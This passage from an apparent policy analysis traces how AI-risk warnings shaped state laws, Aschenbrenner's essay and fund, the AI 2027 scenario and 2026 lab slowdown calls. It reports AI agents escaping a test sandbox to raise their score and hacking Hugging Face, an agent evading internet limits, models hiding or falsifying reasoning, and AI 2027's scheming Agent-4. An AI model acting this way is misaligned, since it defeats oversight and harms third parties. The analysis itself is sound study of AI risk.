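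The thresholds weaken much of the argument that these laws protect large labs from smaller competitors. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from most of the duties in California and Illinois, and SB 1047 would not have covered a model that cost less than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, which they probably would not have done if they had expected it to protect them. Their milder response to SB 53 fits a simpler explanation, that large labs accept rules that place little burden on them.

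The objection is stronger for open models. SB 1047 would have made developers partly responsible for copies modified by others, and the Assembly committee doubted that anyone could guarantee the safety of such copies. About 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can be enough to start changing a model's behaviour, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. Fear of lawsuits might have led developers to stop publishing their models, and start-ups that build on them would then have had to buy access from the largest labs. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by dropping the ban on release.

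Close ties between labs and policy experts are also a concern. One writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the Californian agency that receives incident reports, and one of the paper's advisers has joined OpenAI. Some of this movement is hard to avoid because few people understand frontier AI well enough to regulate it, but it gives outsiders a reason to want independent audits.

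### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws with a federal one. Republicans tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

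In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, disputes the commission's authority to override them. Federal pressure may already have had some effect in Colorado. In May, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued, the state passed a weaker replacement for its law on AI used in decisions such as hiring. The original law concerned discrimination, not catastrophe, and no court had ruled on the suits when the state replaced it.

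The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about advanced AI. The version they introduced in July would stop states from adding new developer duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, the subjects of the California and Illinois laws.

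Industry groups want one national standard because differing state rules are expensive to follow, especially for small firms. Some Republicans join Democrats in opposing a broad federal override of state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks but objects to freezing state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

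The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan has since proposed to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. As of early December, Congress had not overridden the states' frontier AI laws, so SB 53 remained in force and New York's law was due to take effect in January.

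## "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027": the same text read by officials, investors and labs

In the cases so far, founders and legislators mostly read different warnings, which may partly explain why they responded differently. Two long forecasts by former OpenAI employees allow a better comparison, because investors, officials and AI researchers all read the same text. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025.

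A link between a text and a reader's actions can be documented in records from the time, claimed by someone involved, or only inferred from the order of events. Most of the links here are weaker than they first appear.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI considered a leak.

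Two months later, *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) described companies planning trillion-dollar computing clusters and scrambling for every available power contract. The 165-page essay's main forecast was that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner reasoned that OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The computing power used for training and the efficiency of training methods were each improving about threefold a year, for a combined gain of tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. Turning chatbots into agents that could work independently would add more, so he expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by 2027.

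He thought AGI systems would then automate AI research and might compress a decade of progress into a year. Nobody knew how to control the resulting superintelligence. He considered the problem solvable but warned that "failure could easily be catastrophic" (chapter summaries, Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024).

Aschenbrenner argued that democracies had to reach superintelligence before China because it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A comfortable lead would also leave them time for safety work. He predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. Dario Amodei's circle had hoped to use a lead with GPT-3 for safety work, but OpenAI soon opened the model to customers. A government could resist customers more easily, but a close rival would put it under the same pressure.

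Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's dates rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by May 2026 most of the predictions he checked about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of the political proposals had not been adopted, or policy had moved the other way.

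### A fund named after the essay

Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund of the same name alongside the essay. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) already described him that June as the founder of an AGI investment firm. His first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence.

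The fund had grown to about $1.5 billion by October 2025, when Fortune (2025) profiled him. It peaked at $45 billion, according to CNBC figures cited in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (Singh, 2026). In July 2026, AI shares fell while the fund was investing with borrowed money, and it had to sell all its listed shares to Citadel, a larger investment firm. That left about $10 billion, mostly in private companies, and press reports still gave that figure in mid-November.

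Stanciuc's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (2026) reports that Aschenbrenner had returned with a $400 million bet by early August. In a filing on 16 November, the fund disclosed that its listed positions came to $1.58 billion at the end of September. About two-thirds of this was the value of shares on which it held call options, which give a right to buy shares and usually cost far less than the shares themselves. Its largest shareholding was $441 million in SharonAI, an Australian cloud-computing company. If the fund kept those shares, its stake had fallen to about $165 million by mid-November. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reports that he is considering rebuilding the fund and borrowing to invest again.

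The link between the essay and the fund is documented, but Aschenbrenner launched them together, so the essay did not persuade him to start investing. It made him famous and probably helped him raise money. It may also have led his investors to act, but this is an inference, since anyone could see that AI shares were rising.

The fund's effect on the race is also uncertain. When it buys listed shares, the money goes to the previous owners, and the company benefits only if a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money. Its private investments could have a larger effect if they pay for newly issued shares, as Peter Thiel's did at DeepMind. But by 2024 AI companies had many other investors, so this fund was much easier to replace than Thiel's had been in 2010.

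Warnings can also make such a fund lose money, because it bets on AGI arriving soon, and labs or governments may take the danger seriously enough to delay AGI. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) reports that investors came to fear a slowdown in AI development, partly because of comments by Amodei and Sam Altman in September 2026.

### The "Manhattan Project" recommendation

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress on China, published *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, although the commission found that the United States already led the world in AI models. It proposed long-term contracts with AI and data-centre companies and the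 highest priority rating for their supplies. Neither measure concerned safety.

Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, said he had proposed the idea. He told a hearing that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first, according to The Washington Times (2024). Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he said there were "definitely risks along the way", but that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, according to Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025).

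The commission gave no source for the recommendation, and Kuiken did not mention Aschenbrenner in either account. The chapter drew partly on a hearing in February 2024, four months before the essay. Altman had also made the comparison earlier, when he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Elon Musk in 2015. The proposals also differ in substance, since Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence was too much for a start-up to handle, while Kuiken wanted the government to work through contracts with companies.

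As far as is known, the link between Aschenbrenner's essay and the commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project-style AI programme is inferred from timing, and the best evidence for it is indirect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a programme, claims that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years and that it "hit the mainstream" with the essay. That may have made it easier for a commissioner to propose. In an online discussion of the news, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one reader assumed that the essay had influenced the commission, but gave no evidence.

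Another commenter in the same discussion suspected that Ivanka Trump's sharing the essay online mattered more, because her father cares so much about personal loyalty. She did share it, but any effect on him is a guess.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House in 2025, wrote in his newsletter post *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* that he leaned against using the Manhattan Project or nuclear weapons as a guide to AGI. Kuiken's fellow commissioners took their report to lawmakers in early 2025, when Congress was mostly busy with the budget. As of May 2026, Dubach found no sign of the vast public spending or the merger of labs that Aschenbrenner had expected. The recommendation shows that an official body was willing to race, but it does not seem to have sped up the race much.

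### Two endings for one scenario

Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI in 2024, founded the AI Futures Project to produce detailed forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of an invented American company called OpenBrain. By mid-2027 its AI agents do most of its research and make progress ten times faster. They then produce Agent-4, an AI researcher better than any human, while a Chinese rival is close behind.

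OpenBrain's staff find evidence that Agent-4 is secretly working towards its own goals. A small committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, and the story has a different ending for each choice.

In the "Race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 for fear of losing its lead. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals and wins the trust of the government and the army. Once the AI systems no longer need people, they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "Slowdown" ending, the committee brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and returns to older models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a handful of people control the superintelligence. The United States still stays in the race in this ending, and the government gives OpenBrain other companies' computing power so that it can be careful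 without falling behind.

"AI 2027" clearly warns against racing when nobody can control the technology. But it also gives readers who fear China a reason to keep racing, because its characters can slow down safely only while they are ahead.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review published by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, praises the scenario but calls "Race" the only realistic ending and says "Slowdown" depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". Readers who agree have no safety reason to want any developer to win, but those who find "Slowdown" plausible may reasonably want a developer to gain a lead before slowing down.

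### What the vice-president made of it

Kokotajlo discussed his forecast with the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview published on 15 May 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Six days later Douthat published an interview with Vice President JD Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause too.

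Vance himself said he had read the scenario, and Axios' *First look* (2026) repeats his claim as fact. He had no obvious reason to invent it. His answer about a pause follows the reasoning of a government that cannot hold its rival to one, and he could have reached it without reading *AI 2027*. That February, two months before the scenario appeared, he had told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. By May he was willing to discuss the dangers, but Douthat had chosen the subject, so the interviewer may have had more to do with the change than the scenario did.

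A year later Vance praised Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, which urges restraint in developing AI. On 19 May 2026 he said he was looking forward to reading it, according to The Dialog's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026). A week later he said what he had read sounded "very profound", as quoted in Political Wire's *Vance Calls Pope Leo’s AI Warnings Profound* (2026). His praise did not commit him to any policy, and that autumn President Trump refused to slow AI down.

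### Which part of the warning each reader used

| Reader | What they did | Part of the warning that fits best | Evidence that the text caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Launched an AGI fund | AGI is near | Documented link, but he launched both together |
| Investors in his fund | Gave him money to invest | AGI is near | Inferred |
| The China commission | Recommended a government race to AGI | A rival will build it anyway | Inferred from timing |
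| Vance | Doubted that America could pause alone | A rival will build it anyway | He says he read *AI 2027*; no known effect on policy |
| The MIRI reviewer | Recommended *AI 2027* to others | Nobody can control it | Documented in the review |

The most powerful readers responded mainly to the claim that someone else would build the technology. Both texts pair that claim with a warning about losing control, but officials could repeat the claim and leave out the warning. Lawmakers who read only the commission's recommendation would have seen the case for a government AGI project without Aschenbrenner's warning that it might end in catastrophe.

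This counts against the idea that regulators respond to warnings by mitigating the danger, though neither Vance nor the commission was a regulator in the usual sense. Their work concerned national security and competition with China, which were not the responsibility of the California legislators who read the extinction statement. Readers' jobs seem to explain their responses at least as well as the text does.

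The leading labs could not have learned much about their own plans from either document. Axios called Aschenbrenner's essay a useful synthesis of "high-level Silicon Valley conversations". Kokotajlo and colleagues opened *AI 2027* by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Axios reported that *AI 2027* caused a stir among AI researchers, but that is not evidence that any lab moved faster or slower. People outside the industry had more to learn from it.

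### Why the authors published

The *AI 2027* team said its main goal was accuracy. In the introduction, reproduced in *The AI 2027 Report* (2025), the five co-authors called the scenario their "best guess" about the effects of superhuman AI, based on trends, war games, expert comments and experience at OpenAI. They said it was not a recommendation and invited others to write competing scenarios.

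Eli Lifland, one of the five, gave Filan (2026) a similar explanation in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He thought it was "kind of crazy" that nobody else had written a realistic, detailed account of how superintelligence might arrive. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed. Every added event makes the whole sequence less likely, but the detail lets critics say exactly where they disagree.

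The co-authors also wrote that they had "no desire to hype AI". This answers the charge that they meant to excite people about the technology, but not the worry that they would do so anyway. *Introducing AI 2027* lists as a contributor Jonas Vollmer, whose venture firm had invested in Anthropic at an early stage. The investment predated the scenario, so the scenario cannot have caused it, but he stood to gain if readers put more money into AI.

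Kokotajlo told Sun that in writing the scenario he was trying to predict what would happen, not to entertain or to prove that everyone would die, but he accepted that it does "have those effects". Scott Alexander had rewritten the text several times to make it more engaging, which surely helped it reach people like Vance but also gave the team less control over what readers took from it.

Even an accurate scenario of an AI race can do harm if it makes governments more likely to join one. Not publishing *AI 2027* would not have removed that risk, because Aschenbrenner had already argued publicly for reaching superintelligence first and the lab heads were announcing similar dates for its arrival. *AI 2027* at least showed officials a race that ended in human extinction.

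In July 2026 the AI Futures Project added the policy advice that the scenario had left out. Its new plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making labs disclose more and spreading power among more companies and countries. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors think a delay is needed to keep the disruption from outweighing the benefits. They still believe superintelligence will come eventually, but they treat its timing as a choice governments can make. Readers who accept that have much less reason to race than those who believe, as Altman did in 2015, that AI almost certainly cannot be stopped.

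## The 2026 warnings from inside the labs: companies ask for a slowdown and the White House declines

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its plan to delay superintelligence. That same month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs asked the American government to help slow AI down. By mid-September, the heads of four leading labs had backed the idea. Three of them had warned of extinction from AI in 2023 but had not signed the letter that asked for a pause.

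### The Hugging Face attack and the employees' letter

On 4 June, Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors with little human oversight, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*.

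Seven weeks later, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed environment during a test of hacking skills, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on the test. METR, the testing non-profit once called ARC Evals, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, but Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

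Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, shortly afterwards. They included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. While the 2023 pause letter had asked the labs to stop, *Pacing the Frontier* asked Washington to support an international framework for slowing development, because "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials.

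### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes him as saying of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

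Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He stayed at Anthropic and said he believed the company was trying its best.

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack suggested what stronger agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

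Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now expected to learn a great deal from an extra year or two. Gan's case for a common rule on pace depends on the same expectation.

His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could check training as well as finished models. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law made cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which did not require it to slow down.

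Altman agreed the same weekend and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Demis Hassabis also supported Amodei's proposal. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg was the exception, implying on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

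### What the labs held back and what they released

OpenAI had begun to slow its training before Amodei's essay. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it later explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

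A larger pause followed in September, after an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, but gave no end date. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

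| 2026 | What labs held back | What labs released |
|---|---|---|
| August to early September | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest run; Anthropic paused riskier training environments | GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
| Mid-September to October | OpenAI paused most work on its strongest models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
| November | Anthropic moved its next large training run to January | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November), Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |

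These were real sacrifices, which shows that labs did not respond to warnings only by racing, but they were partial. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after classifying it as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework, though it restricted the most dangerous functions. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost that mocks Amodei, reports four Gemini 4 releases by Google between mid-October and 18 November. If that is right, Google's support for a slower pace had little visible effect on its products.

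A lab can also keep selling its existing models while it pauses work on the next one. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) made this objection in June, calling a pause by competitors "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in. But Anthropic depends so heavily on new models that a long pause would soon cost it money.

### The White House declines

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had rejected a pause four days before Amodei's essay appeared. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Bessent was explaining the government's refusal to act with the same inevitability claim that Altman had made to Musk in 2015.

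President Donald Trump gave a similar answer to Amodei. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". By 14 September Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Axios*. Besides fear of China, he had an economic reason to refuse, because about 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI and a slowdown could have hurt many investors and voters.

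On 29 September Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under the accord, which has no legal force, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Amodei later noted that it included steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The White House therefore accepted some of the checking he wanted but none of the limits on speed.

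China's response gave Bessent some support. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given it grounds for suspicion because he wanted tighter limits on exports of advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes. Yet on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Neither limits what anyone may build, but two countries that wanted to restrain each other would first need contact of this kind.

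Members of Congress were more alarmed than the president. Within about two days of Coxon's resignation, Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 20-year prison terms for developing superintelligence, and a Democratic congresswoman also called for a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. By the start of December, Congress had passed no law limiting the pace of AI.

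### Unreleased models and the proposals of 30 November

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, citing more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some employees wanted to stop training new models. Sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people checking them. The sources also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

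The sources were anonymous, so readers cannot tell how typical they were. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports this, because unreleased models carried it out. The attack also shows a weakness in Musk's suggestion that labs continue their research but withhold the results. The public would be safer from misuse, but the labs would still be running the systems they find hardest to control, and fewer outsiders would know what those systems could do.

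Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Smaller research projects continued. He said the company wanted to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is still much shorter than the extra years he had hoped for in September.

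Anthropic also began testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked Congress to require such waits of every frontier lab. The proposed law would set the waits at 60 to 90 days and let officials extend them, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Suppose a new model takes six months to build, and each model helps build the next in half the time. The first four generations would take a little over 11 months, and all the later ones together would take less than one month more. Three 14-day waits between the first four generations would add only six weeks, while three 90-day waits would add about nine months. A fixed wait matters most when development has become very fast, which is when people have the least time to study each model.

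The United States could also lose its lead because of the waits. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers did not wait at all, the American lead would disappear after two to six generations. This is the strongest version of Bessent's objection, but it assumes that Chinese labs would keep advancing at the same speed once they had fewer new American models to learn from.

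Amodei's other principles would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let officials stop a lab from training or using a dangerous model, even internally. A law based on these principles would go far beyond those in California, New York and Illinois. He still rejected a halt as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he thinks it can be built safely.

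Outsiders cannot check much of what Anthropic said it had done. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody else saw the original date for pretraining, and that Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready. The claim is more credible because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. Evaluators might eventually verify such promises, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the labs have so far given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

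Altman and Greg Brockman followed Amodei a few hours later, calling for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each level of capability. OpenAI suggested measuring these levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish its own results over time. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

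That uncertainty is a good argument for binding rules. Yet Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes that Altman and Brockman did not mention laws or the American government. In September OpenAI had asked for mandatory national regulation. Without enforcement, each lab would have the same reason to break shared standards as labs have to break the voluntary pledges in Gan's model.

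### Forecasts or incidents

Forecasts alone had not slowed the labs. Altman and Musk had read Bostrom by early 2015, and no lab adopted the pause proposed in 2023. OpenAI's two main pauses in 2026 both came after its agents escaped their restrictions.

Anthropic's decisions fit this pattern less well. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, it called for a way to pause, and it says no incident caused its November delay. Its own experience of Claude writing most of its code was part of what had changed by June. Amodei's reasoning in September combined the attack, which showed him how agents might misbehave, with a forecast, based on the trend in capabilities, that they would soon be able to do far more harm.

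Tan's model predicts that a "warning shot" will not slow equally safe developers. OpenAI did slow down, which is consistent with the model because OpenAI learned from the attack that its own systems were less safe than it had thought. In the model, a lab that considers itself less safe than its rival has a reason not to go first. Other labs could more easily treat the attack as somebody else's failure, which Amodei urged them not to do.

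The reach of Coxon's post shows how much a warning's audience depends on timing. The post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, in which he complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first two days. Leike had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, so a lack of expertise cannot explain his smaller audience.

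Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to public anger about data centres, which turned into majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them quickly was not a good thing. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 100 million views do not make Coxon more likely to be right than Leike. The Hugging Face attack probably contributed too, since it happened after Sharma left and before Coxon did.

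Anthropic's call for a way to pause, the employees' letter and OpenAI's first pause all came before the post, so it can't explain why the labs began to change course. It may have affected the timing of Amodei's essay four days later, and it very likely prompted the senators to act, since they had no agents of their own to observe.

### Whether the warnings are sales talk

Sceptics have suggested that extinction warnings advertise a powerful product, distract from present harms, or help large companies get rules that keep out competitors. In June Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said the big companies were joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. After Amodei's November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up,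 said that rules aimed at labs with large legal teams would let those labs write the rules and shut others out.

Advertising is a poor explanation for some of what the labs said, because business customers have little reason to buy agents whose developer admits that it lost control of them. Share prices don't clearly show the motive either. Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's first essay. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of his second essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay.

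The suspicion about protective rules is harder to dismiss. A waiting period would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, but slowing everyone down would also help the leading companies stay ahead. Amodei wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, advised people to look at lobbying, because technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI's president, Brockman, had helped fund a campaign against Bores. Amodei does better on this test than Brockman. In 2025 he campaigned publicly against a federal ban on state AI laws, and he still wants states to be free to pass stricter ones.

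In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls all these theories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are equally worried, that the lab heads gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very foolish. To support the first claim, he cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. He also lists people who risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and Coxon probably gave up millions.

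One of his examples is weaker than he suggests, because he describes Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company in the same paragraph in which he says Hinton quit Google. The survey shows only that many people hold this belief without being paid to, which makes it plausible that lab heads do too. The early warnings are better evidence of what the lab heads themselves believe. Amodei was discussing AI catastrophe by 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so he did not invent the danger to promote Claude.

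But a sincere belief can also be profitable. Someone who has long thought AI both dangerous and enormously powerful has reason to build it, to raise money for it and to believe that their own company is the careful one. Readers cannot tell from early statements whether that belief in their own company is honest or merely convenient. Decisions in which safety and profit conflicted are better evidence. OpenAI's pauses and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra count in OpenAI's favour. Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June counts in Anthropic's favour, since Amodei said the delay probably lost the company much of a several-month lead.

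Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic went ahead with its own on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an IPO, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei could argue that a careful lab needs the money to stay at the frontier and influence the others. Anthropic's founders made the same argument in 2021 on a much smaller scale, but the company now has shareholders who will lose money if it slows down for long.

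## Whether the net effect of the warnings can be estimated

Risk warnings helped create some of the leading labs, and later helped produce the institutes, laws and pauses meant to restrain them. Whether the warnings did more good than harm depends on how large each effect was. Estimates of the harm, measured by how much sooner AI arrived, range from a week or two to seven years.

### Defining the quantity

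The net effect is the chance of catastrophe with the warnings minus the chance without them. If the chance is 11% now and would otherwise have been 10%, the warnings raised it by 1 percentage point.

Any estimate of the warnings' net effect depends on which warnings are imagined to be missing. Removing one author's work from history would change less than removing everyone's, because warnings, like companies, are partly replaceable. If Eliezer Yudkowsky had never written about AI, someone else would probably have raised the alarm, perhaps later or less persuasively. *Which Future?* (2026), by the physicist Michael Nielsen, traces the fear that machines might take over back to Samuel Butler's nineteenth-century novel *Erewhon*, which the computing pioneer Alan Turing acknowledged in his early writing.

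*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* describes an invented history with almost no warnings. Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never worry about AI, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Language models spread through the world's offices in the spring of 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's actual release, and nobody discusses catastrophe. The story is fiction, and its author accepts that it cannot show what would have happened. But in it AI comes later and people are less ready, so the arrival date alone is not enough to tell which history is safer.

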